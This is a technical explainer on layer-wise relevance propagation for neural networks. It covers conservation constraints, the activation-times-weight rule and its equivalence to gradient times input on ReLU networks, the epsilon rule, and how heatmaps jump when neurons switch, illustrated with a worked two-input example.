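# The activation-times-weight rule in layer-wise relevance propagation, its failures and its alternatives

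## How LRP shares out a network's score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. A trained network computes a score for an input, for example a photograph's score for the class "rooster". LRP divides that score among the parts of the input, giving each pixel a positive or negative share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP needs no retraining or second model, and takes roughly as long as one backward pass through the network.

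Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the score. LRP instead tries to explain the whole score, including why it isn't zero. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Sensitivity analysis gives large values to the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter". LRP assigns its relevance to the scooter-like structures instead, since the street as it stands is hardly evidence of a scooter.

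### From inputs to a score

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron i outputs one number, its activation a_i; in the first layer the activations are simply the input values. A connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer has a weight w_ij, a number that training has fixed. The product of activation and weight is the contribution of i to j:

z_ij = a_i w_ij

Neuron j adds up all the contributions that reach it, together with a constant of its own, the bias b_j, which is the same for every input. The total is the neuron's pre-activation:

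z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the activation a_j. Work on LRP usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a_j = max(0, z_j), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These formulas also cover the convolutional layers of image networks, since a convolution is a weighted sum in which many neurons share the same weights.

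The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class, which computes that class's score, or logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, but LRP normally leaves that step out. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the logit of the class they want to explain. This is usually the class the network predicted, but when the network has made a mistake, one can instead start from the correct class and look for the parts of the image that supported it. Bach and colleagues interpret a positive score as meaning that the object is present, a negative score as meaning that it is absent, and zero as the point of greatest uncertainty.

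The example from here on is a small network with no biases. It has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, two ReLU neurons, h1 and h2, and one output neuron. The weights from x1 and x2 are 5 and −9 for h1, and 1 and 1 for h2.

| Neuron | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × (−9) = −9 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 3 |

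The output neuron has no ReLU and adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1, to give a score of 1 + 3 = 4. The activation of h2 is the sum of two modest contributions with the same sign, while the activation of h1 is what remains after two large contributions almost cancel.

### Relevance, messages and the backward pass

The computation just described, from inputs to score, is the forward pass. LRP adds a backward pass, which starts at the output and works towards the inputs one layer at a time. It assigns each neuron j a relevance R_j. The output neuron's relevance is the score itself, here 4, and every other neuron's relevance is its share of that score.

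Relevance travels along the same connections as the activations did, in the opposite direction. The part of neuron j's relevance that goes back to neuron i is a message, written R_i←j. Bach and colleagues place two constraints on the messages. The first is that a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

The sum runs over all the neurons j in the next layer to which i contributes. The second is that a neuron passes on all the relevance it holds:

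Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

Here the sum runs over the neurons i that contribute to j.

Conservation follows in two lines. Add up the second equation over all neurons j of a layer: the layer's total relevance equals the sum of all the messages that leave it. Now group those same messages by the neuron that receives them. By the first equation each group adds up to some R_i, so the total is also the relevance of the layer below. Repeating the step from layer to layer gives

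f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

where f(x) is the score and the last sum runs over the inputs p. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compare the condition at each hidden neuron to Kirchhoff's current law, by which the current that flows into a junction of a circuit equals the current that flows out. They prove that any flow of relevance with this balance at every hidden neuron delivers the full output score to the inputs, even in networks whose connections skip layers. Their proof counts each bias as an extra input with the value 1, so some of the score may end up there and not on a pixel.

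Most implementations leave the biases out of the heatmap, so conservation holds only approximately. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on attribution as a game, describes relevance as conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb. Stabilisers are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. The example network has no biases, so its whole score of 4 can reach x1 and x2.

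### Why conservation is not enough

The two constraints do not fully determine the backward pass. In the example network it consists of six messages, two from the output neuron and two from each hidden neuron, but the constraints supply only three equations. The output neuron's messages must add up to 4, and those of h1 and of h2 must add up to whatever each of them received. Three of the six numbers therefore remain free. For example, one could send the whole score to h1 and from there to x2 without breaking either constraint, but the explanation would be absurd because x2's contribution to h1 is −9.

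Bach and colleagues define LRP by a list of conditions, "not given as an algorithm", and any way of computing messages that meets those conditions counts as LRP. The literature therefore describes multiple LRP rules, each of which is a formula for the messages. Each layer's calculation needs only the relevance that has arrived from the layer above, so a user can apply different rules in different layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for explaining neural networks, points out this independence.

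To show that conservation alone does not make a rule sensible, Bach and colleagues constructed a counterexample. They took a linear classifier, whose score is a bias plus one term for each input, and split the score in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. Write c_d for the term of input d. Then

R_d = f(x) · |c_d| / Σ_d' |c_d'|

The shares add up to f(x), as conservation requires, but the fraction is never negative, so every input gets the sign of the score. Suppose a classifier tells urban scenes from others, and in one picture the buildings add 5 to the score and the trees subtract 3. With no bias, the score is 2. The absolute-value split gives the buildings 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 and the trees 2 × 3/8 = 0.75, so the trees count as evidence for an urban scene. If the picture had fewer buildings and more trees, with terms of 3 for the buildings and −5 for the trees, the score would be −2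 and the buildings would count as evidence against an urban scene.

For the linear case, Bach and colleagues preferred a simpler split, in which each input keeps its own term and any bias is divided equally among the inputs. In the urban picture, the buildings then get 5 and the trees get −3. These also add up to 2, and now positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

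The weakness in the counterexample also appears outside linear models. Gibaru and Nyiri describe choosing a rule as choosing a reference, which is one number for each connection, taken from the forward pass. Each neuron divides its relevance in proportion to these numbers. Gibaru and Nyiri show that if none of the numbers is negative, every relevance in the network has the sign of the output. Absolute contributions are one such reference, so adding layers does not restore the lost signs. Their theorem determines the relevances once someone has chosen a reference, but they note that it does not determine which reference to use or guarantee that the result is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network uses.

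Conservation alone allows too many ways to share out relevance, so another condition is needed. Bach and colleagues suggested an ordering condition. When a neuron's relevance and the sum of its contributions are both positive, a larger positive contribution should not get a smaller share than a smaller one. This is reasonable, but it would not have ruled out their own counterexample, because splitting by absolute size also preserves the order among positive contributions. Requiring signs to carry meaning does rule it out. Bach and colleagues wanted this of the final heatmap, but they chose not to include a matching condition on the messages in the definition of LRP.

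Samek, Arras and colleagues list conservation and signed relevance among the properties an explanation should have. They add that relevance should depend on both whether a feature is present in the input and whether the model uses it. A derivative lacks this third property even in a linear model, where it equals the weight and is therefore the same for every input. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation from which such a list would follow.

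*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), covers methods that, like LRP, divide a prediction into one number per input feature. It treats the conservation rule as one of five choices that determine what those numbers mean. The others include what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them with the heatmap. For LRP, that means at least naming the score explained and the rule used in each layer.

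The first rule Bach and colleagues proposed makes each message proportional to its contribution, which is the activation times the weight. They left open whether this proportionality could be justified analytically.

### Heatmaps and deletion tests

Relevance for an image is usually shown as a heatmap, a picture the same size as the input in which each pixel's colour stands for its relevance, often red for positive and blue for negative. If the image has several colour channels, their relevances are added at each pixel. Bach and colleagues divide all values by the largest absolute value in the image, so they lie between −1 and 1. This makes the pattern easy to see but hides its scale, so an image with faint evidence for a class gets colours as strong as one with overwhelming evidence. For comparisons between images, they suggest a common scale. A heatmap can also highlight areas outside the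 object. In networks they trained on handwritten digits, the blank space at the top of a "4" had strong positive relevance for the class "4", because a stroke there would have closed the loop and made a "9".

How plausible a heatmap looks to a person is therefore a poor measure of its quality, and a deletion test is more objective. The test removes parts of the input in order of relevance, highest first, and records the score after each removal. If the score depends on the parts the heatmap marks as most relevant, it should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues ran this test on single pixels in images of digits. Pixel values ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped black and white. As a control, they flipped the pixels with relevance closest to zero, which should have little effect on the score.

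Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of chance. They summarised the fall of the score in one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

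AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, L is the number of removals, and the result is averaged over all images in the data set. A larger area means that the score falls more steeply early on. The area is useful for comparing heatmaps of the same network on the same images. It is harder to interpret across networks, because a badly trained classifier produces poor heatmaps whatever the method.

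A deletion test also depends only on how the relevances rank the parts, not on their values. In the urban scene, the absolute-value split (1.25 and 0.75) and the split by terms (5 and −3) both rank the buildings above the trees. If the buildings and the trees are the parts removed, both splits get the same AOPC, even though the trees count as evidence for a city in the first and against one in the second.

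## The basic rule: activation times weight

The rule that Bach and colleagues proposed first goes by several names in the literature: the basic rule, LRP-0 or the z-rule. It divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions that went into its pre-activation:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) R_j = (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

A neuron i that supplied half of neuron j's pre-activation therefore gets half of j's relevance.

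Published versions of the rule differ in the denominator. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* includes the bias b_j in the denominator z_j, whereas Bach and colleagues originally used only the sum of the contributions. The two versions are the same in a network without biases.

### Reasons for proportional shares

Bach and colleagues wanted the messages in the backward pass to reflect what the neurons had passed to each other during classification. In the forward pass, neuron i acts on neuron j by adding a_i w_ij to its input sum, so this product is the natural basis for the message. It includes both factors because neuron i adds nothing to the sum if either its activation or the weight is zero.

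The rule also gives the expected answer for a linear model. Without a bias, the score f(x) is the sum of one term per input, so z_j and R_j both equal f(x) and cancel, leaving each input's own term as its relevance. Bach and colleagues preferred this split for linear models.

When R_j and z_j are both positive, larger contributions also get larger messages, because the factor R_j / z_j is the same for every neuron that feeds j. Bach and colleagues suggested this ordering condition. They also pointed out that the formula contains no derivative, so it applies even to activation functions that jump from one value to another. The formula needs an adaptation when z_j is zero, and a z_j close to zero produces very large messages, which make heatmaps noisy.

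These reasons make the rule plausible, but they do not rule out alternatives. Gibaru and Nyiri later derived it from a minimisation problem. Among all flows of relevance that conserve the score, the basic rule divides relevance at each neuron in the way closest to the signed contributions. Closeness here is measured by relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. But Gibaru and Nyiri chose the signed contributions as the reference, so their derivation cannot justify that choice.

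### Signs and zeros in the example

In the example network, the output neuron holds a relevance of 4 and received contributions of 1 from h1 and 3 from h2. The hidden neurons therefore get (1/4) × 4 = 1 and (3/4) × 4 = 3. Each of them then divides its relevance between the inputs:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | (10/1) × 1 = 10 | (−9/1) × 1 = −9 |
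| h2 | 3 | (2/3) × 3 = 2 | (1/3) × 3 = 1 |
| Total for the input | | 12 | −8 |

The inputs' relevances add up to 12 − 8 = 4, as conservation requires, but x1's relevance is three times the total score. The ratio z_ij / z_j is a share between 0 and 1 only when all the contributions to a neuron have the same sign. At h1, where the signs differ, the ratios are 10 and −9.

The message to x2 is negative because x2 lowered h1's pre-activation, which is still positive. The ratio z_ij / z_j is therefore negative, so the message has the opposite sign to h1's relevance. Bach and colleagues describe such a neuron as one that "fires against the overall trend" of the neuron above it.

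Two negative contributions along a path cancel out. Suppose the weight from h1 to the output were −1 instead of 1. The score would be −1 + 3 = 2, and h1 would have a relevance of −1 because it lowers the score. Its messages would be (10/1) × (−1) = −10 to x1 and (−9/1) × (−1) = 9 to x2. With the messages from h2 added, x1 would get −8 and x2 would get 10. It makes sense for x2 to get positive relevance from h1, because x2 supports the class by lowering the activation of a neuron that counts against it.

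A neuron with an activation of zero gets no relevance, whatever its weights, because all its contributions are zero. A connection with a weight of zero likewise carries no relevance. At the input, a pixel with the value 0 always gets a relevance of 0, even if changing the pixel would change the score. Whether that is reasonable depends on what 0 represents in the data, because the rule implicitly compares each input with 0.

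### Why the rule equals gradient × input on ReLU networks

Gradient × input is a simpler explanation method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input, which an ordinary backward pass provides. On a network whose only activation function is ReLU, applying the basic rule in every layer gives exactly the same numbers. Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. pointed out the connection in 2016. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* credits the equivalence to Ancona et al. (2018).

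The proof works down from the output. The claim is that every neuron's relevance has the form

R_j = a_j c_j

where c_j is the derivative of the score with respect to a_j. This is true of the output neuron: its relevance is its own activation, so c = 1, and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is also 1.

Now suppose the claim is true for every neuron j in some layer, and consider a neuron i in the layer below. If j is active, ReLU has left its pre-activation unchanged, so a_j = z_j. The message from j to i is then

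R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j c_j = a_i w_ij c_j

The pre-activation has cancelled. If j is silent, then a_j = 0, so j has no relevance and its message is zero. Adding up the messages gives

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij c_j, over the active neurons j

So R_i also has the form a_i c_i, with c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j over the active neurons.

It remains to show that this c_i is a derivative. A small change in a_i changes each pre-activation z_j by w_ij times as much. An active ReLU neuron passes the change on at full size, and a silent one blocks it. Each change in a_j then changes the score by c_j times as much. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a_i is therefore the sum of w_ij c_j over the active neurons, which is c_i. Repeating the step down to the first layer gives, for each input p,

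R_p = x_p · ∂f/∂x_p

In the example, both hidden neurons are active and connect to the output with a weight of 1, so c = 1 for each. The derivative with respect to x1 is 5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6, and the derivative with respect to x2 is −9 × 1 + 1 × 1 = −8. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 6 × 2 = 12 and −8 × 1 = −8, the same relevances as before.

Gibaru and Nyiri extend the result to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several activations. All the relevance goes to the neuron with the largest activation, which is also the only one with a nonzero derivative.

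Division by the pre-activation has no effect on the result in these networks, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives the same heatmap as an ordinary backward pass followed by one multiplication. The basic rule therefore depends on the network's derivatives, which are determined only by the function the network computes. Two ReLU networks with different weights but the same outputs for every input get the same heatmaps, a property Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance. An input that never affects the score gets no relevance, even if it has strong connections whose effects cancel. Sarpong and Commey note that some other LRP rules do give relevance to such inputs.

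### Why the products add up to the score

Bach and colleagues had argued against explanations based on the derivative at the input, partly because a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. This is true of functions in general, but ReLU networks without biases do have such a relationship, which explains how gradient × input can conserve the score.

Multiply every input of such a network by a positive number t. Every pre-activation in the first hidden layer is then t times as large, and so is every activation, because max(0, tz) = t · max(0, z). The same happens in each following layer, so

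f(tx) = t · f(x)

Mathematicians call a function with this property positively homogeneous of degree one. In the example, doubling the inputs to 4 and 2 gives activations of 2 and 6 and a score of 8. Differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to t. The left side gives Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p, with the derivatives taken at tx, and the right side gives f(x). Setting t = 1 yields Euler's theorem for this kind of function:

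Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the relevances. Gradient × input can add up to the prediction even when the model is not linear, as in the example network, where the products add up to 4. Sarpong and Commey write that this happens only if the model is linear, which is too strict.

Another way to see this is through a Taylor approximation, which predicts a function's value at one point from its value and derivatives at another. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes gradient × input as an approximation of this kind between the actual input and an input of all zeros, ignoring both the approximation error and the score at zero. For a ReLU network without biases, both of these are zero. Every point on the straight line from zero to the input is a scaled copy of the input with the same neurons active, so the function is linear along that line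 and the approximation is exact.

The same argument applies to integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a line from a baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient × input as its one-step approximation with a baseline of zero. On these networks one step is enough, because the derivative is constant along the line.

With biases, f(tx) no longer equals t · f(x), and the products for the inputs generally don't add up to the score. The difference is the contribution of the biases.

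### Where the equivalence ends

The proof used one fact about ReLU, that a_j = z_j whenever the neuron is active. For another activation function g, with a_j = g(z_j), the same steps give

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (g(z_j) / z_j) · c_j

The chain rule has the slope g′(z_j) in place of the ratio g(z_j) / z_j. On a graph of g, the ratio is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point the neuron has reached, and g′ is the slope of the curve at that point. ReLU consists of two straight pieces that both start from the origin, so the two slopes agree everywhere except at the kink. On a curved function they can be far apart:

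| Activation function | Pre-activation z | Ratio g(z)/z | Slope g′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| GELU | −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The function tanh levels off towards 1, so a neuron with a pre-activation of 2 hardly responds to small changes, although its activation is close to the maximum. Gradient × input therefore passes little back through it, while the basic rule passes back almost seven times as much. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. It dips slightly below zero for negative z, and at −1 the ratio of activation to pre-activation and the slope have opposite signs. The extreme case is a neuron that outputs 1 when its pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is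 undefined, so gradient × input passes nothing back through the neuron, while the basic rule still divides its relevance among its inputs.

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the two methods on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with GELU neurons. On 200 photographs, the rank correlation between the methods' heatmaps was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pixels in the same order. They also ran a deletion test, blurring patches once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. The area between the two score curves, which is larger for a better ranking, was 0.216 for the basic rule and 0.063 for gradient × input. This is some evidence that the ratio is the better choice when the two differ, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of GELU, because the basic rule also treated the scale of the network's normalisation layers as fixed, whereas the derivative accounted for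 how it changes with the input.

The sources seem to disagree about biases. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence with gradient × input to networks without biases, while Gibaru and Nyiri allow them. The difference lies in the denominator, since the equivalence holds with biases only if z_j includes them. Suppose h2 has a bias of 1, so that its activation becomes 4 and the score 5. If z_j includes the bias, h2 sends 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. The inputs again get 12 and −8, which is still gradient × input because the bias did not change the derivatives. If the denominator contains only the contributions, h2 divides all of its 4 between the inputs, and they get about 12.67 and −7.67. These add up to the full score of 5 but no longer equal gradient × input.

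Sarpong and Commey add that the equivalence fails when different layers use different rules. A constant in the denominator also breaks it, because z_j no longer cancels exactly, but the error is small when the constant is small compared with z_j.

Gibaru and Nyiri also identify an exception at hidden neurons without an activation function. The contributions to such a neuron rarely cancel exactly in practice, but when they do, as with 10 and −10, its activation is zero and the basic rule assigns it no relevance. The derivative still passes through it, so gradient × input can give the two inputs large values of opposite sign.

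### Three meanings of "contribution"

People who call an input's relevance its contribution to the score may mean the share it sent forward, the response of the score to a small change in it, or the effect of removing it. In a linear model without a bias, these hardly differ: an input's term is what it sends forward, what the score loses if the input becomes zero, and, after division by the input's value, the score's response to a small change. In a network they come apart. For the example network, the numbers are:

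| Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance under the basic rule | 12 | −8 |
| Amount sent forward along active paths | 12 | −8 |
| Change in the score per unit of a small change | 6 | −8 |
| Score lost when the input becomes 0 | 3 | −8 |

**The share sent forward.** The basic rule matches this meaning best. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the derivative of a ReLU network's output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if it passes through an inactive neuron. Multiplying each term by the input gives the amount the input sent along that path. For x1, the path through h1 carries 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 and the path through h2 carries 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. This calculation takes the set of active neurons as given, so it doesn't credit an input for switching a neuron on or off.

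Sensitivity analysis uses the derivative to measure how the score responds to a small change in an input. On ReLU networks, the basic rule's relevance equals this derivative times the input, so it measures the response to a small proportional change. If x1 rises by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, the score rises by 0.12, which is 1% of x1's relevance of 12. The derivative measures the response per unit instead, so it can rank the inputs differently. In absolute value, x2 has the larger derivative and x1 the larger relevance.

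Both descriptions hold only as long as no neuron switches on or off. If x2 rises from 1 to more than about 1.11, its negative contribution to h1 outweighs the positive one from x1, and h1 switches off. Beyond that point, the score rises by 1 per unit of x2 instead of falling by 8.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion, which replaces part of the input with a reference value and records how much the score falls. With 0 as the reference, removing x2 leaves activations of 10 and 2, so the score rises from 4 to 12. This matches x2's relevance of −8, because both hidden neurons stay active. Removing x1 gives h1 a pre-activation of −9, which ReLU turns into 0, and leaves h2 at 1. The score falls from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, although the relevance of x1 is 12. The basic rule counts x1's full contribution of 10 to h1, but the activation of h1 was only 1, so removing x1 could lower it by at most 1.

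The two effects of removal, 3 and −8, add up to −5, not the score of 4. If the inputs are removed one after the other, the losses do add up to the score, but they depend on the order. Removing x2 first gives losses of −8 for x2 and 12 for x1, the same values as the basic rule. Removing x1 first gives losses of 3 for x1 and 1 for x2. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average the losses over all orders. Here they are 7.5 for x1 and −3.5 for x2, both less extreme than the basic rule's values.

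Inactive neurons can cause a larger error. If x2 is 2 instead of 1, h1 has a pre-activation of 10 − 18 = −8 and is inactive, h2 has an activation of 4, and the score is again 4. The basic rule gives each input a relevance of 2, all of it through h2. But setting x2 to 0 would raise h1 to 10 and the score to 12, so x2 lowers the score by 8. The rule misses this effect and gives x2 positive relevance because the effect occurs through h1, which is inactive and therefore has no relevance to redistribute. A deletion test would reveal the error, since the rule ranks the two inputs equally but removing x1 lowers the score to 2 and removing x2 raises it to 12.

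## Cancelling contributions and the ε-rule

In the example network, h1 receives contributions of 10 and −9, so its pre-activation is their sum, 1. The basic rule divides by this sum, which causes three problems. If the contributions cancel exactly, the rule divides by zero. If they almost cancel, the neuron turns a small relevance into large messages of opposite sign. If a small change in the input then switches the neuron off, these messages disappear abruptly. In a deep network with many such neurons, the heatmap can therefore change erratically from one input to the next.

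The usual remedy is the ε-rule, which adds a constant to the denominator. Even a tiny constant prevents division by zero, but a much larger constant is needed to reduce the large messages and the erratic changes, and it also discards part of the score.

### Division by zero

If the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron is exactly zero, its activation and relevance are zero too, and the basic rule divides 0 by 0. A computer represents the result as "not a number", and any sum that includes this value also becomes "not a number", so a single such neuron can spoil a whole heatmap. The uncontroversial remedy is to set the neuron's messages to zero, as Gibaru and Nyiri do, because it passed nothing forward.

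An output neuron is a harder case because it has no ReLU. If its contributions cancel, the score is 0, so there is no relevance to distribute and the heatmap is blank. This is consistent with conservation, but an input with no evidence at all would produce the same heatmap.

### Amplification

The neuron h1 has a relevance of 1 and sends out 10 and −9. The messages add up to 1, so conservation holds, but their absolute values add up to 19. In general, the basic rule multiplies the absolute amount of relevance at neuron j by

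Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j|

In a network without biases, this factor is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign, as at h2. It grows without limit as z_j approaches zero.

Whether amplification is an error depends on what relevance should measure. The 10 is correct if relevance measures the amount x1 sent forward through h1, but far too large if it measures how much the score would drop without x1.

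Large relevances of opposite sign also appear in full-sized networks. Gibaru and Nyiri applied the basic rule to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 dense layers. On average across 200 photographs, half the relevance in the heatmaps was negative. The sign alternated from pixel to pixel, and the values largely cancelled within patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the relevance of a patch is a small difference between large sums, like the pre-activation of h1.

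### Do small denominators make relevance unbounded?

Bach and colleagues say a drawback of the basic rule is that messages can become unbounded when z_j is small. This is true for a fixed R_j. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 and contributions of 10 and −9.99 would send out messages of 1,000 and −999.

However, in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, R_j equals z_j c_j rather than staying fixed, where c_j is the derivative of the score with respect to a_j. So z_j cancels and the message is z_ij c_j, as in the proof that the rule equals gradient × input. The message's size depends on the contribution and the layers above j, not on how close z_j is to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri describe this as a product of the form 0 · ∞ with a finite limit.

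The example shows the same thing if x1 stays at 2 and x2 rises slowly from 1:

| x2 | Pre-activation of h1 | Relevance of h1 | Ratio z_ij / z_j for x1 | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | −9 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | −9.9 |
| 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | −9.99 |
| 1.12 | −0.08 | 0 | −125 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio grows a hundredfold between the first row and the third, but the relevance of h1 shrinks by the same factor, so the message to x1 stays at 10. The argument also holds in networks with biases, as long as the denominator includes them. A small denominator doesn't make messages larger, though they can still be large if the contributions or the derivatives are large.

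The danger is real when R_j does not shrink along with the denominator. This can happen in several ways.

Leaving a neuron's bias out of the denominator can produce very large relevances. If h1 has a bias of 1 and x2 is 1.11, the contributions add up to 0.01, but the activation and the relevance are both 1.01. With only the contributions in the denominator, x1 receives 1,010 and x2 receives about −1,009. If the contributions cancelled exactly, the rule would divide a relevance of 1 by zero, which a convention for 0/0 would not cover. Bach and colleagues avoid this by including the bias in z_j in their formulas for multilayer networks.

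**Other activation functions.** For an activation function g, the message becomes z_ij · (g(z_j) / z_j) · c_j. As z_j approaches zero, the ratio g(z_j) / z_j approaches 1 for tanh and 0.5 for GELU, so the message stays finite. The logistic sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z_j = 0, so its ratio has no upper limit and is already about 50 at z_j = 0.01. Bach and colleagues proposed the rule for functions that are zero at zero, and named tanh and ReLU as examples.

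Using a different rule in the layer above can give a neuron relevance that is out of proportion to its activation. Suppose the weight from h1 to the output is −1 and x2 is again 1.11, so the score is 3.11 − 0.01 = 3.10. One setting of the αβ-rule assigns a neuron's negative contributions a total of −1 times its relevance, however small they are. Because h1 makes the only negative contribution, it receives −3.10. The basic rule in the layer below then multiplies this by 1,000 and −999, which gives −3,100 for x1 and about 3,097 for x2.

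Common practice mostly avoids this combination. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a Julia package for LRP, describes the basic rule as common in upper layers, the ε-rule in middle layers and the γ-rule in lower layers. In a ReLU network, all three rules give each neuron relevance in proportion to its activation, so the denominators in the layers below cause no problems.

Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers to about seven significant digits, so subtracting 9.999999 from 10 leaves hardly any correct digits. If a program adds the contributions in a different order during the backward pass, it may divide by a slightly different z_j from the one contained in R_j, and the two no longer cancel. On networks with only ReLU and max-pooling neurons, computing gradient × input directly avoids the division. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the basic rule conserved the scores of VGG-16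 in single precision with a relative error of at most 0.0000009, so rounding need not be a serious problem even in a network with millions of neurons.

### Jumps where a neuron switches

The last two rows of the table show a different problem. The relevances are bounded, but the explanation changes sharply while the prediction stays the same. When x2 rises from 1.11 to 1.12, h1 switches off. The relevance of x1 then falls from 12 to 2, and that of x2 rises from −8.88 to 1.12, but the score is 3.12 in both cases.

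Gibaru and Nyiri calculated the size of this jump. When a ReLU neuron j switches on, the relevance of input p changes by

Δ_p = x_p · (∂z_j / ∂x_p) · c_j

At the switching point of h1, x2 is 10/9. The change is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 for x1 and (10/9) × (−9) × 1 = −10 for x2. If biases count as inputs, the changes always add up to zero, because a neuron switches exactly where its weighted inputs sum to zero. A smaller step in the input doesn't reduce the jump, since its size depends on the contributions that cancel at j.

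The z+-rule, which gives relevance only to positive contributions, has no such jump. When x2 is 1.11, it passes all of h1's relevance of 0.01 to x1, and this amount shrinks smoothly to zero as h1 switches off. Gibaru and Nyiri prove this continuity for switching points where only one neuron changes its state. The continuity does not extend to max-pooling, where a tiny change can move all the relevance between two activations tied for the maximum, whatever the rule. For example, if the score is the larger of two inputs that both equal a, the relevances can change from (a, 0) to (0, a).

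They then measured how sensitive the heatmaps of VGG-16 were to noise. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and compared the heatmaps before and after. The noise changed the score by 0.000005 at the median. It switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons and changed the winner in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The table gives the median change in each heatmap, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between pixels:

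| Rule | Change in the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.5% |
| z+-rule | 0.06% |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1, adapted to conserve relevance at every neuron | 0.073% |
| The same rule with weights that depend on each neuron's activation | 0.11% |

The basic rule was therefore 14 to 25 times as sensitive as the others. This agrees with the theory, but the test does not isolate the cause. Many neurons changed state at once, whereas the theorem concerns one at a time, and max-pooling winners changed about 16 times as often as ReLU neurons. A change of winner can make relevances jump under every rule, and the jumps may have been larger under the basic rule because its relevances are larger. A change of 1.5% is also small in absolute terms, although one would expect noise this faint to cause no change at all. Gibaru and Nyiri did not test the ε-rule.

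### Shattered gradients

A deep network has many neurons that can switch, and the effects of switching accumulate. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* while trying to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built ReLU networks with one input, one output, 200 neurons in each hidden layer and random initial weights. They then calculated the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2.

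In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one input was almost useless for predicting the derivative at the next.

A short calculation explains the effect. The derivative with respect to neuron i is c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, summed over the active neurons j in the next layer. Suppose each layer has N neurons and random weights with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common choice for ReLU networks. About half of the neurons are active for a given input, so the variance of c_i is N/2 × 2/N = 1 times that of c_j, and derivatives keep their typical size from layer to layer.

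For two different inputs, a weight adds to the covariance of their derivatives only if neuron j is active for both. If the neurons switch independently for the two inputs, this is true of a quarter of them, and the covariance shrinks by a factor of N/4 × 2/N = 1/2 per layer. After L layers, the correlation between the derivatives is

1 / 2^L

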